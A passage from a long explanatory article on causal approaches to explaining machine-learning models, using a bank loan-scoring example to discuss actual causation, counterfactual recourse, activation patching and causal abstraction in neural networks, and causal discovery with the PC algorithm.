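Results from a laboratory device with lamps and light sensors were similar. The experimenters had measured the true effects by setting each lamp themselves. FADO's largest estimate, 0.92, was for a passive sensor that influenced nothing, ahead of the blue light, whose true effect was 1.70. In this case there was a warning sign, because the estimates for the misleading sensors varied the most when Flaxman and colleagues repeated the analysis on random resamples of the table. Across their tests, such variation was a good guide to which estimates were least accurate.

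### Why the answer depends on the training examples

Some of FADO's errors would remain even with unlimited data. Suppose the bank gives it only income and savings, which have a correlation of 0.71, and asks for the effect of income on savings. The feature intervention effect is twice the correlation, 1.41, if income raises savings, but zero if savings raise income. Both causal directions fit the bank's normally distributed records equally well.

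FADO's best answer is then a weighted average of the two effects, because it learns to minimise its average squared error. If the two explanations were equally common in training, the answer would be 0.71, which is wrong under both. If income raised savings in nine out of ten training models, the answer would be 1.27. Adding more applicants to the table would not change either number.

Flaxman and colleagues simulated the same situation with a correlation of 0.6. The average answer had a squared error of 0.36 whichever explanation was true. Treating the correlation as causal gave an error near zero in one case and 1.44 in the other. They also proved that no method using only the table can guarantee an error below 0.36 in both cases.

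The ambiguity often disappears when the noise is not normally distributed, because the shape of its distribution then provides evidence of the causal direction. In linear models with five features, FADO's correlation with the true effects was 0.98 with non-normal noise and 0.79 with normal noise. LiNGAM, a causal discovery method designed for linear models with non-normal noise and no hidden confounders, scored 1.00 and 0.39. FADO is therefore less accurate than a specialised method whose assumptions hold, but its accuracy drops less when those assumptions fail.

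Resampling the table understates the uncertainty because every resample contains the same ambiguity. In linear models where the data could not determine the causal direction, intervals that should have contained the true effect 95 per cent of the time did so for only 25 per cent of the real causes.

The loan data have normally distributed noise and a hidden confounder, so FADO's estimates for the bank would depend heavily on its training examples. Only about one in six of these came from a family with hidden confounders. If the bank thinks unrecorded influences such as tenure are more common than that, it would need to retrain the network on a different mixture of examples. With do-Shapley values, the bank could instead add the suspected confounder to the graph and check whether the effects are still identifiable.

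## The causes of one decision and how it could have gone otherwise

Suppose the bank refuses an applicant with average income and savings, so that I = 0 and S = 0. The applicant's score is 0, and the bank approves only applicants who score at least 3. The simplest way to check whether a fact caused the refusal is to ask whether the bank would have approved the loan if that fact had been different. The applicant's savings pass this test, since savings of 1.5 would have raised the score to 3.

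### Two reasons that each suffice

The test fails when a decision has more than one sufficient reason. Suppose the bank also refuses everyone with a default on record, and this applicant has one. The bank would still have refused if either the default or the low score had been absent, because the other was enough for a refusal. Neither counts as a cause under the test, so the refusal is left without one.

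Halpern and Pearl developed a definition of an actual cause that covers such cases. Armoni-Friedmann, Chockler and Kelly (2025), in *Evaluation of Black-Box XAI Approaches for Predictors of Values of Boolean Formulae*, restate its modified version. A set of facts is an actual cause of an outcome under three conditions:

1. The facts and the outcome both occurred.
2. Changing the facts would have prevented the outcome, if necessary while some other variables stayed at the values they actually had.
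3. No smaller part of the set meets the second condition.

The default and the low score meet all three conditions as a pair. Changing both would have led to an approval, but changing only one would not. By convention, Halpern calls each member of such a set a cause, so both facts are causes.

The second condition mentions other variables because one reason can pre-empt another. Suppose a computer immediately rejects anyone with a default, and a clerk checks the scores of the remaining applicants. The default still fails the simple test, because without it the clerk would have refused the loan for the low score. But the clerk never refused this application. If we keep that fixed and remove the default, the loan goes through, so the default is a cause by itself. The low score is not a cause, since the computer would have rejected the applicant whatever the score.

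The degree of responsibility extends this yes-or-no definition by measuring how much each cause matters. It equals 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other facts that would have to change for the outcome to depend on this one. If an applicant has two problems and either is sufficient for refusal, each has a responsibility of 1/2. With ten such problems, each would have 1/10. If the bank refused only people who had both problems, removing either would prevent the refusal, so each would have a responsibility of 1. Unlike Shapley values, degrees of responsibility don't have to add up to a fixed total.

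### Finding responsible inputs in a network

Degrees of responsibility are easy to compute for a logical formula in which each variable appears once, but the general problem is intractable. Armoni-Friedmann and colleagues therefore propose B-ReX, an approximate method for trained models. It splits the inputs into blocks and masks combinations of them to find, for each block, how many others must change before the output depends on it. It then divides the blocks that matter into smaller ones and repeats.

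They tested B-ReX on networks trained to reproduce random logical formulas with 3 to 10 variables, for which they could calculate the exact responsibilities. They measured how far each method's answer was from the exact one using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when the two match. For ten-variable formulas that could include operations such as XOR, B-ReX averaged 0.072, compared with 0.105 for integrated gradients, a method based on the slopes of the network's output, and 0.269 for Shapley values.

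The comparison favours B-ReX because B-ReX was built to estimate responsibility. In the formula "A or B", when A is true and B is false, A has a responsibility of 1 and B has 0. If each is true half of the time, their Shapley values are 0.375 and −0.125. B's value is negative because, when A is unknown, learning that B is false makes a true result less likely. Both sets of values are correct. B-ReX was not the best method in every test. When two XOR operations had to be true together, it identified exactly the relevant inputs in 64 per cent of cases, compared with 77 per cent for a simpler slope-based method.

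B-ReX treats the inputs as causally independent. This is reasonable for the variables in a formula but, as the paper acknowledges, may not be for tabular data. In the bank's data, for example, income affects savings.

### How necessary and how sufficient

Someone who explains a decision often doesn't know everything about the case, so whether a change would have altered the decision is itself uncertain. Two probabilities express this. Let x be a favourable value of a feature and x′ a less favourable one. Then

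probability of necessity = P(refused under do(X = x′) | X = x, approved)

probability of sufficiency = P(approved under do(X = x) | X = x′, refused).

The first is the chance that an approved applicant would have been refused if they had had the worse value. The second is the chance that a refused applicant would have been approved if they had had the better one.

*Explaining Black-Box Algorithms Using Probabilistic Contrastive Counterfactuals* (Galhotra, Pradhan and Salimi, 2021) presents LEWIS, a system that ranks features by sufficiency when it explains a refusal and by necessity when it explains an approval. In the paper's example, Maeve, who was refused a loan, would have had a 28 per cent chance of approval if the loan had been for furniture. Irrfan, who got a loan, would have had a 53 per cent chance of refusal with a worse credit history.

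Computing these probabilities exactly takes the full causal equations. LEWIS needs only the causal graph and past records, provided that the decision is monotone, meaning that moving from x′ to x never turns an approval into a refusal. If nothing confounds the feature and the decision, the formulas are

necessity = [P(refused | x′) − P(refused | x)] / P(approved | x)

sufficiency = [P(approved | x) − P(approved | x′)] / P(refused | x′).

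With measured confounders, LEWIS averages over their values, much as the adjustment formula does.

In the loan example, savings vary among people with the same income, so the bank approves 1.7 per cent of applicants with an income of 0 and 50 per cent of those with an income of 2. The necessity of the higher income is (0.983 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 0.97, and its sufficiency is (0.5 − 0.017) / 0.983 = 0.49. Almost everyone who got a loan with an income of 2 would have been refused if their income had been 0. Of the applicants refused with an income of 0, only about half would have got a loan if they had earned 2.

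The 49 per cent applies to a refused applicant when we know only their income. The applicant with savings of 0 saves exactly the typical amount for that income, so an income of 2 would have raised savings to 1 and the score to exactly 3. For this person, the probability of sufficiency is 1. A percentage from LEWIS therefore depends on which facts about the person are used to calculate it.

Without monotonicity, records and a graph give only a range, which can be very wide. For the reminder letter in the first section, the probability that the letter was necessary for a payment could be anything from 0 to 1. Galhotra and colleagues tested milder violations of monotonicity on simulated credit data. Their estimates stayed within 5 per cent of the true values as long as fewer than a quarter of approved applicants would have been rejected with the supposedly better value.

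A feature's probabilities of sufficiency and necessity can differ greatly. In a German dataset of 1,000 bank customers, an applicant's current account status and credit history had near-perfect sufficiency but low necessity, a difference that a single importance score would have hidden. Successful applicants usually had several things in their favour, so losing one rarely changed the decision.

### Sufficient changes to an image

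Probabilities of sufficiency can also explain models whose inputs have no everyday meaning, such as the pixels of a photograph. *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations* (Bjøru, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues, 2025) puts a causal model of concepts such as age, grey hair and glasses in front of an image classifier. To test a change to a concept, the method works out how the other concepts would respond, generates a picture to match, and runs the classifier on it.

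One test of the method used a network that sorts photographs of celebrities into young and old. For people without grey hair whom the network had classified as young, grey hair would have changed the answer with a probability of 0.318. The figure was 0.580 for men and 0.181 for women. Adding glasses had almost no effect (0.002).

The causal links between concepts made a difference for another network, which judged attractiveness. For young women without make-up whom it had classified as unattractive, adding make-up had a sufficiency of 0.410 when related features, such as the apparent shape of the nose, could change in response, and 0.353 when those features were held fixed.

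These figures depend on the causal model and on the generated pictures. A language model supplied the direction of many of the arrows. The pictures with grey hair were of comparatively poor quality, so the 0.318 may partly reflect the effect of image flaws on the classifier.

### Explanations with conditions attached

Sometimes a fact is enough to produce a decision only if nobody changes something else. *Causal Explanations and XAI* (Beckers, 2022) includes such conditions in the explanation. In one of its examples, a bank approves a loan if income plus five times savings exceeds 225,000. Savings equal an initial deposit plus 30 per cent of income. An applicant with an income of 50,000 and a deposit of 25,000 has savings of 40,000 and gets the loan.

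The income and the deposit are "weakly sufficient" for approval, because they lead to it if everything else takes its normal course. But an applicant who is told that they suffice may spend 20,000 of the savings, and the bank will then refuse. Savings of 45,001 are "directly sufficient", because they guarantee approval whatever the (non-negative) income and the deposit are. Beckers also accepts explanations that are not directly sufficient. He defines a sufficient explanation as a set of facts together with a list of variables that nobody may interfere with. The income and the deposit explain the approval, provided that the applicant leaves the savings alone.

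Beckers bases his own definition of an actual cause on this idea. A fact is a cause, compared with some alternative, if it belongs to a sufficient explanation with no superfluous parts, and the alternative could not take its place without making the explanation worse. Suppose a fire in an office sets off the sprinklers, which put it out. Given working sprinklers, the fire suffices for the building to survive. But the absence of a fire would also suffice, even without working sprinklers, so the fire is not a cause of the building's survival.

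Under this definition, a cause can also fail the "but for" test. An applicant with an income of 250,000 and savings of 50,000 would still get the loan if the income fell to 200,000. But only the higher income guarantees the loan without any savings, so it counts as a cause. This is useful to know for someone who plans to take a lower-paid job and spend the savings.

Beckers proves that if the inputs do not affect one another, weak and direct sufficiency are the same, and so are several rival definitions of a cause. Methods that assume independent inputs, such as B-ReX, cannot distinguish these concepts.

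Beckers assumes a complete, deterministic causal model, which few users have. Zečević, Dhami and Kersting (2026), in *Causal Articulation Theory (CAT)*, also start from a structural causal model and apply a small set of rules to it to answer a why-question about one case. The rules work recursively through the graph and use the direction of each effect. Such an explanation could trace a borrower's poor repayment to low savings, and the low savings to a low income.

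### The closest change

Many refused applicants care less about the causes of the decision than about how to get a different one. In 2017, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell proposed explaining a decision by the smallest change in the inputs that would have reversed it. As Baron (2023) sets out in *Explainable AI and Causal Understanding*, their method looks for new inputs x′ that minimise

λ (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′),

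where f is the model, y′ is the desired output and x is the person's actual inputs. A large λ forces the output close to y′. The distance d adds up the changes in all the inputs, each divided by that input's median absolute deviation, which is the typical distance from its median. This puts inputs with different units on a common scale.

In the bank example, the median absolute deviation is about 0.95 for income and 0.67 for savings. Raising the applicant's score from 0 to 3 would take an increase of 6 in income alone, a distance of 6.3, or 1.5 in savings alone, a distance of 2.2. No combination of the two changes is closer, so the explanation is that the bank would have approved the loan if savings had been 1.5.

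A different distance measure can give a different explanation. With the ordinary straight-line distance, the closest change would raise income by 0.35 and savings by 1.41.

Baron argues that such explanations always identify causes of the model's output but may leave others out. He uses Woodward's account of causation, under which an input is a cause if some change to it alone would change the output. Any change that reverses the decision identifies at least one cause, or a group of inputs that together form one. But a list of the smallest changes can omit an input that would have to change more to reverse the decision. The bank's explanation mentions savings but not income, even though an income of 6 would also have led to approval.

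The omission can be deliberate. Baron imagines an applicant who suspects that his race affected a bank's decision. A dishonest bank could choose a distance measure that places every change of race further away than any other change, so that race never appears in an explanation. Even honest designers often exclude race and similar attributes, because nobody can act on advice to change them. An applicant who wants to contest the decision could then miss the most important fact.

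Baron's remedy is to give people two lists, one of all the causes and one of practical changes. The complete list must also include inputs that matter only in combination, and he leaves open whether anyone could compute it for a large model. It also might not be very informative, because in a linear score without limits on the inputs, changing any input with a non-zero coefficient far enough can reverse any decision. The bank's complete list would therefore always name both income and savings, even if one of them mattered little in a particular case. The list would still let Alex find out whether race could have made a difference.

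### From changed values to actions

The closest-change method treats inputs as numbers that someone can set separately. In *Algorithmic Recourse*, Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020) object that when a person acts to get a better decision, changing one feature affects others. If our applicant followed the advice to raise income by 6, savings would also rise by 3 and the score would rise by 9, three times as much as necessary.

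In other cases the advice may not work at all. Karimi and his co-authors describe rice farmers who learn that their predicted yield would have been higher at a greater altitude. But moving uphill also lowers the temperature, by about 1°C per 100 metres, so the prediction might stay the same.

They prove that changing only the features named in a closest-change explanation generally guarantees the described result only if those features affect no others. Keeping the affected features fixed as well could force the result, but this takes effort that is not included in the distance. For example, to keep savings at 0 after a raise, the applicant would have to spend the extra money.

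Their alternative, causal recourse, searches for the cheapest set of interventions that would reverse the decision:

minimise cost(A) subject to approval after the actions A.

The three-step counterfactual procedure predicts the person's features after each possible set of actions. For our applicant, the noise in savings is U₂ = 0. An income of 2 would therefore bring savings of 1 and a score of 0.5 × 2 + 2 × 1 = 3, so the necessary raise is 2 rather than 6.

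This changes the recommendation as well as the amount. If we measure effort by the earlier distance and count only what the applicant actively changes, raising income takes 2.1 and adding 1.5 to savings takes 2.2. Raising income is now slightly easier, whereas saving more was clearly the better option under the closest-change method. The actual effort differs from person to person, and many people would find it easier to save more than to get a raise.

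The smaller raise works only if savings rise with income. If the applicant spent the extra money, the score would be 1, and the bank would refuse again. Beckers would therefore say that an income of 0 instead of 2 explains the refusal as long as savings continue to follow income. Similarly, a raise of 6 is the smallest that works only if savings stay at 0.

LEWIS also offers recourse, but the actions it recommends need only succeed with a chosen probability. Galhotra and colleagues tested the method on 1,000 simulated people who had received unfavourable decisions, with the required probability set at 90 per cent. The recommended actions met this requirement at the lowest possible cost in every case.

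### A better score or better repayment

The search for the cheapest action takes account only of the decision. It ignores whether the applicant will actually repay any better. Three ways of reaching a score of 3 have very different effects on the repayment index:

| Action | Rise in score | Rise in repayment |
|---|---|---|
| Raise income by 6 and keep savings at 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Raise income by 2 and let savings respond | 3 | 2 |
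| Add 1.5 to savings | 3 | 3 |

Income helps repayment only through savings, so after the first action the bank would lend to someone who is no more likely to repay than before. The second action does make repayment more likely, but a third of the rise in the score reflects longer job tenure, which a raise does not bring. Only extra savings improve the chance of repayment as much as the score suggests.

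An applicant who raises their score without improving the outcome is gaming the model, even if they are honest and following the bank's advice. In an extreme example from Beckers, customers with savings above 1,000,000 rent safety deposit boxes, so a model could learn from past data that everyone with a box gets a loan. Renting a box would change that model's prediction but would not make the applicant richer.

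The bank could avoid recommending such actions by also requiring expected repayment to rise by 3. Income would then have to rise by 3 instead of 2, at a cost of 3.1, and the option with the lowest cost would be to save 1.5 more, at 2.2. That is slightly more than the cost of raising income by 2, but the bank would get the repayment that its score predicts. However, the bank would need more causal knowledge. To predict the new score, it needs to know only how income affects savings, but to predict repayment it also needs to know how savings affect repayment.

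Advice that improves only an applicant's score can also make the score less reliable. If many applicants raised their incomes without longer tenure, income would become a weaker sign of tenure. The bank would then have to reduce the coefficient on income when it retrained the model, and later applicants could no longer rely on the same advice.

### What the bank can guarantee

So far the bank has known exactly how savings respond to income. In practice it would estimate this from data. Karimi, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2020) show in *Algorithmic recourse under imperfect causal knowledge* that if an action affects other features, guaranteeing its success in general requires knowing the true equations. No amount of data, even from experiments, can replace this knowledge.

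A second applicant, with an income of 0 and savings of 0.5, shows why. These savings are half a unit more than is typical, and they give a score of 1. Under the equation S = 0.5 I + U₂, raising income to 1.33 would raise savings to 1.17 and the score to 3. But the sign of U₂ might flip at incomes above 1, so that people who save more than others on a low income would save less than others on a high one. The same raise would then reduce savings to 0.17 and leave the score at 1.

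The second rule is odd, but even an experiment could not rule it out, as with the reminder letter. U₂ is equally likely to be positive or negative, so both rules produce the same spread of savings at every income level.

Karimi, von Kügelgen and colleagues therefore aim for actions that will probably succeed, and offer two methods. The first assumes that each equation has normally distributed noise added to it. It averages over many equations that could have produced the data, and recommends an action only if the expected output exceeds the threshold by a margin that grows with the uncertainty.

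The second method makes no assumption about the form of the equations. It estimates how an action would work on average for people who resemble the applicant in the features that the action does not affect. In the loan example, the bank records no feature that a change in income would leave unaffected, so the comparison group is everyone. An income of 2 would get half of these people approved, and the recommended income would have to be 3.2 for a 90 per cent chance of approval. That is 1.2 units more than the applicant with average savings needs, because the method does not use the applicant's own savings to infer anything about U₂.

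In tests on simulated and partly simulated loan data, methods that relied on a single estimated set of equations often recommended actions that failed or took more effort than necessary. The second method was the better choice when the noise in the equations was not simply additive. Both methods still require a correct causal graph.

Savings are an exception in the loan example, because no other input depends on them. The bank can promise the first applicant, without knowing any causal equation, that 1.5 more in savings will bring the score to 3 if income stays the same. The promise covers only the current score and threshold.

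## Intervening on variables inside a neural network

The bank's score goes straight from inputs to output, but a neural network has steps in between. It passes its inputs through layers of computing units called neurons. Each neuron combines values from the layer before, and the last layer produces the output. The values that neurons compute along the way are also variables, and the network's formulas are the equations of their structural causal model.

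Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, point out that neural networks are unusually easy to experiment on, because anyone with access to a network's internals can read every value and set any of them. It is harder to find out what the values represent.

### Copying a value from one run to another

Geiger and colleagues illustrate the basic experiment with a network that adds three numbers, x, y and z. A person might add x and y first, then add z. To test whether the network does the same, we need to find a part of it that might hold x + y.

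We first run the network on a base input, (1, 2, 3), and get 6. Then we run it on a source input, (4, 5, 6), get 15, and record the value at the chosen place. We then run the base input again, but overwrite the value at that place with the recorded one. If the place holds the sum of the first two numbers, the output becomes 4 + 5 + 3 = 12. If the network does not use the place, the output stays at 6. Researchers call this an interchange intervention or activation patching.

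The prediction has to hold for every pair of inputs, or in practice for a large sample, because a single pair may not show which sum a place holds. In this example, each source number is three more than its base number, so a place that held x + z or y + z would also give 12. With the source (4, 5, 9), x + y still gives 12, but the other two sums give 15.

The choice of inputs also matters because some neurons respond to the absence of a concept. *What is Missing?* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues, 2026) shows that image classifiers contain neurons whose activity falls when a concept appears, such as the snout of a different dog breed. Standard methods highlight only what is in the picture, so they miss this causal relation unless someone also tests pictures of other breeds. Similarly, copying values between two loan applicants with clean records would not show that a network lowers the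 score for a past default.

### How much of an effect passes through one component

Causal mediation analysis splits a total effect into a direct effect and an indirect effect that runs through a mediator. In *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) treated a neuron or other component of a network as the mediator and used copying to measure how much of an effect runs through it.

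Their case was gender bias in GPT-2, a language model from 2019. After "The nurse said that", the model gave "he" a probability of 3.1 per cent and "she" 22.4 per cent, a ratio of 0.14. With "man" in place of "nurse", the ratio was 13.1. The total effect is the relative change in this ratio, about 93. For any one neuron, the two parts are:

- Direct effect: change the word to "man", but hold the neuron at its value for "nurse".
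- Indirect effect: keep the word "nurse", but give the neuron its value for "man".

Researchers can run a network on the same sentence with each word in turn, so they can measure the effect of changing the word in a single case as well as on average. An experiment on people can measure only the average effect.

Vig and colleagues also studied attention heads, which control how much the network draws on each of the other words when it processes a given word. In one set of sentences about occupations, intervening on 10 of the 144 heads in a small version of GPT-2 had as large an effect as intervening on all of them. The strongest heads were in the middle layers, and an untrained network showed no such pattern.

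The direct and indirect effects roughly added up to the total, which surprised the researchers because they don't have to in a non-linear model. If an output changed only when both the word and the neuron changed, the direct and indirect effects would both be zero. A small indirect effect therefore doesn't prove that a component is unimportant.

### Testing a simple causal model as a summary

Mediation analysis shows which parts of a network matter, and causal abstraction tests a claim about what those parts compute. A researcher writes down a small causal model, such as "add the first two numbers, then add the third", and matches each of its variables to a part of the network. The small model is a causal abstraction of the network if intervening on a variable and intervening on its matching part always lead to the same output. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) describes this as the two having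 the same counterfactual behaviour.

Geiger and colleagues tried this on BERT, an early language model, after training it to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or neither. The correct answers came from a logical procedure that compares matching phrases and combines the results, so parts of that procedure could serve as small causal models. BERT was right 88 per cent of the time, compared with 46 per cent for a simpler network.

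The researchers swapped internal values among 1,000 sentence pairs, which gave a million combinations of base and source. They then looked for the largest group of examples in which every swap had the predicted result. BERT had a sizeable group for almost all the phrase comparisons, but the simpler network's groups were much smaller. This was only a partial success, because each summary describes BERT only on its own group of examples.

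The same study shows the advantage of interventions over probes, a common alternative in which a small model is trained to read a quantity off a network's internal values. Probes found information about one of the phrase comparisons at nearly every place tested, but swaps showed that the network used it at only a few. A probe detects a correlation, so it can find information that the network never uses.

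A variable can be spread across several neurons. Suppose a network stores I + S in one neuron and I − S in another, and computes the bank's score as 1.25 times the first minus 0.75 times the second, which equals 0.5 I + 2 S. Savings is then half the difference between the two neurons. Copying that combination from the applicant with income and savings of 2 to the applicant with 0 and 0 raises the score from 0 to 4, as it should. Copying only the first neuron would raise it to 5, and copying only the second would leave it at 0.

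Distributed alignment search, the method in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023), looks for such combinations automatically. It adjusts a rotation of the internal values until swaps produce the outputs that the small causal model predicts. Researchers usually measure success by the share of swaps on new inputs that produce the predicted outputs.

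### The effects of concepts in a text

When the input is text, people usually want to know the effect of something the text describes, such as the quality of a meal, and not of single words. The effect of a concept on one output is

f(text if the concept had been c′) − f(actual text, with concept c),

where the writer and the rest of the situation stay the same. Nobody can observe the review that the same diner would have written after a worse meal. Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022), in *CEBaB*, therefore paid people to write it. Starting from 2,299 restaurant reviews, the writers changed what each review conveyed about the food, service, noise or ambiance and left everything else alone, which produced 15,089 texts in all. Other people rated each text from one to five stars.

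These texts can be used to measure what affects human ratings and a model's predictions. Changing the food from bad to good raised human ratings by 1.84 stars on average and BERT's predicted ratings by 1.90. The same change in service raised them by 0.98 and 1.42, so service affected the model's ratings more than people's.

Abraham and colleagues then checked whether leading explanation methods could estimate the changes in the model's output. As a baseline, they compared the model's output for each review with its output for another real review that had the desired combination of good and bad aspects. This simple matching beat almost all the explanation methods.

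That result dates from 2022 and concerns models that are now old. Later that year, *Causal Proxy Models for Concept-Based Model Explanations* (2022) used 19,684 pairs of original and edited reviews as training data. Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026) built a more recent benchmark, *LIBERTy*, which uses a language model instead of human editors. They wrote structural causal models for three kinds of text, including job applicants' CVs, and had the language model turn each set of variable values into a document. To create a counterfactual, they change one concept, recompute everything downstream with the same noise, and have the language model write the document again.

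CEBaB measures direct effects, because its editors held the other aspects fixed, while in LIBERTy the other concepts respond to the change, which gives a total effect. Methods based on matching again did best on LIBERTy, though they left substantial room for improvement. Some of the models tested, such as GPT-4o, barely reacted to changes in demographic concepts, possibly because their developers had trained them not to. LIBERTy's counterfactuals are exact, but only for artificial documents whose causes the researchers had specified.

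### Many explanations for one network

Usually no such answer key exists for the inside of a network, and passing the copying test is weaker evidence than it seems. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if the mapping between network and algorithm can be arbitrarily complicated, almost any network matches almost any algorithm that gives the same outputs. The main assumptions are that different inputs never lead to identical internal values and that every output can be reached from every layer.

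The reason is that the internal values then still contain the whole input. A sufficiently complicated mapping can recover the input, carry out the algorithm itself, and write back values that produce the required output, so the network appears to implement the algorithm even when it doesn't.

Sutter and colleagues showed that this also happens in practice. They tested language models on completing sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to" with the right name. With non-linear mappings, a simple algorithm for the task matched the models perfectly on new examples, even when the models had random weights and could not do the task. With linear mappings, only the fully trained model came close to a perfect match. The theorem does not guarantee that the non-linear mapping can be learned from limited data.

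Even when the mappings are limited, more than one explanation can fit a network. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a tiny network, with two hidden layers of three neurons, to compute XOR. XOR can be computed as "at least one is true, but not both" or as "only the first is true, or only the second", which use different intermediate steps. The researchers searched the network exhaustively and found 85 circuits, or parts of the network, that computed XOR perfectly by themselves. Each circuit had, on average, more than 500 consistent interpretations in terms of logical steps. When the researchers started from two candidate algorithms instead, they found 159 perfect mappings, including some for each algorithm.

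Larger networks had more explanations. When the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number but did not get rid of the problem. These are toy networks, and Méloux and colleagues accept that large language models may differ. But they think anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger models should show why.

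### Links that the network never uses

Even linear mappings can create a causal link that plays no part in the network's normal operation. Suppose one neuron holds an applicant's score and another holds +1 or −1 for the branch where the person applied, but no later part of the network uses the branch neuron. Two applicants both score 0, the first at branch −1 and the second at branch +1. An experimenter copies the sum of the two neurons from the second applicant's run into the first applicant's run, and keeps the first run's value for score minus branch. The sum and the difference are then both 1, so the first applicant's score rises from 0 to 1. The experiment makes the branch appear to affect the score, although it never does in normal use.

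In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) found such links in real language models using mappings only slightly more flexible than rotations. In one test, the gender of a sentence's subject seemed to control whether the verb was singular or plural, so that "woman" led to "are". A competent model of English would not plausibly work this way.

Their second case is more worrying because the explanation was plausible. The researchers tested whether Llama 3.1, which adds two-digit numbers almost perfectly, has an internal variable for carrying the one. They found a combination of internal values that behaved like this variable. If it were the carry variable, copying it from the run for 18 + 11, where nothing carries, into the run for 27 + 64 would change the answer from 91 to 81, and swaps of this kind often worked. But removing the combination reduced the model's accuracy only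 from 99.1 to 98.8 per cent, about as much as removing random directions did. This is strong evidence that the model adds without the combination, but not proof, because models can sometimes compensate for a missing part.

### Changing one feature without disturbing others

Someone who has found a genuine internal feature may want to change it alone. This is difficult when the directions that represent two features overlap. If the overlap is 0.3, increasing one feature by 10 also raises the measured value of the other by 3.

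In *Superposition Without Interference?*, Miller, Draye and Schölkopf (2026) tried to reduce the overlap. They used a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites a network's internal values as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. They gave theirs a dictionary of 65,536 features and trained it with a penalty on overlapping features. They then inserted it into Gemma 2 2B, a small language model, and adjusted the model to work with it.

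The test replaced one man's name with another inside the model while it solved a word problem. The new name appeared in the solution 62.2 per cent of the time without the penalty and 74.9 per cent of the time under the strongest penalty. The model's accuracy on the problems stayed about the same. Two other measures of unwanted change also improved under the strongest penalty, but weaker penalties gave mixed results.

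A quarter of the swaps still failed, and the task was easy, because a person's name has no effect on the answer to a sum. Changing a feature that later steps depend on would be a harder test. The method also changes the model, so a bank could use it to build a system that is easier to control, but not to explain a model already in use.

### Uses in banking

Banks have begun to take an interest in this research, called mechanistic interpretability. *Mechanistic interpretability of large language models* (2024) discussed it for the financial services industry. In *Beyond the Black Box*, Tatsat and Shater (2025), of Barclays, write that it is not yet widely adopted, but they expect it to become vital as banks use more language models, partly to keep those models in line with regulation. On a podcast in October 2026, they discussed their method for using it to monitor AI (Cesa and Cardona Castellanos,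 2026, *Ariye Shater and Hariom Tatsat on AI explainability*).

Monitoring is a sensible place to start because it doesn't need a unique explanation. If an internal signal reliably predicts bad outputs on new cases, the bank can use it even if several explanations of the signal fit equally well. Méloux and colleagues describe a similar pragmatic view that an explanation only has to help people predict or control the model.

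A bank that tells a regulator how its model reaches decisions makes a stronger claim. The regulator could reasonably ask whether the mapping was linear, whether it also "works" on an untrained copy of the network, and what happens when someone removes the supposed variable. Answering these questions requires access to the model's internals. A bank that rents a closed model would have to rely on the provider or change only the inputs, as CEBaB does.

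Even a perfect set of experiments would leave some questions unanswered. Suppose a network computes the bank's score and has an internal value equal to 0.5 I. One analyst might label it "half of income" and another "estimated job tenure", because 0.5 I is also the best estimate of tenure the bank can make. Both labels fit every applicant and every intervention, so no experiment on the network could show which is right.

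## Where the causal graph comes from and what errors in it do

Most of the methods described so far need a causal graph, and the loan example came with a correct one. A real bank would have to find its own. It could run experiments, ask experts, infer the arrows from data or ask a language model to propose them.

### Experiments and experts

Experiments give the most direct evidence about an arrow. The bank cannot set its customers' incomes, but it could pay a bonus into the savings accounts of a random half of them. If the two halves then have the same average income, savings do not raise income, at least over the period studied. The correlation between savings and income must have another source, such as an effect of income on savings or a common cause.

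When experiments would be too slow, costly or unethical, people usually draw the graph from what they know about the subject. Srivastava, Nagalapatti and colleagues (2025), in *Realizing LLMs' Causal Potential Requires Science-Grounded, Novel Benchmarks*, describe how researchers built several recent scientific graphs. For a graph of Alzheimer's disease, five experts each drew a version, and the versions differed substantially. The researchers kept every arrow that at least two experts had drawn, even if the other three had left it out. For a graph of bus delays in Sweden, experts listed only some arrows that must exist and some that cannot.

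Data can help check an expert's graph. The loan graph, for example, implies that tenure and savings are unrelated among people with the same income, which anyone with data on all three can test. Passing such a test doesn't prove the graph correct, because other graphs can imply the same thing.

### The PC algorithm

Causal discovery algorithms start from the patterns of independence in the data and look for graphs that would produce them. The PC algorithm, named after its inventors Peter Spirtes and Clark Glymour, is a classic example. Salgado, Kendall and Ceberio (2026), in *A Causal Argumentation Method for Explainability of Machine Learning Models*, explain its steps, which we can apply to tenure, income and savings:

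1. Connect every pair of variables with a plain line.
2. Delete the line between any two variables that are independent, either overall or when others are held fixed. Tenure and savings have a correlation of 0.5 overall but zero among people with the same income, so their line goes. This leaves tenure – income – savings.
3. Add arrowheads wherever the pattern of independence shows a collider, then any others that follow from these.

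Four graphs have the lines that remain after step 2:

| Graph | Tenure and savings overall | Among people with the same income |
|---|---|---|
| Chain: tenure → income → savings | Correlated | Unrelated |
| Reverse chain: savings → income → tenure | Correlated | Unrelated |
| Fork: tenure ← income → savings | Correlated | Unrelated |
| Collider: tenure → income ← savings | Unrelated | Correlated |

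The data rule out the collider. But the two chains and the fork imply the same independences, so PC leaves both lines without arrowheads. Researchers call such a set of graphs a Markov equivalence class. Data on more applicants would not help, because tests of independence cannot distinguish graphs in the same class.

If the bank also had repayment figures for these people, PC would find the collider from the first section. Holding repayment fixed as well as income makes tenure and savings correlated, so PC would draw arrows from tenure and savings into repayment. PC still could not determine whether income affects savings.

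PC assumes that there are no hidden common causes and that the data are "faithful", meaning that no two effects happen to cancel out. In one version of the loan example from an earlier section, tenure lowers repayment by two units, so income and repayment are uncorrelated. If the bank had no record of tenure, PC would treat savings as a common effect of income and repayment and draw an arrow from repayment to savings, when the real arrow goes the other way.

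Exact cancellation is rare, but Salgado and colleagues note that near-cancellation can cause errors in the independence tests when samples are modest. *CauTion* (2026) points out that when PC gets an independence test wrong, the error carries over into the directions of the arrows.

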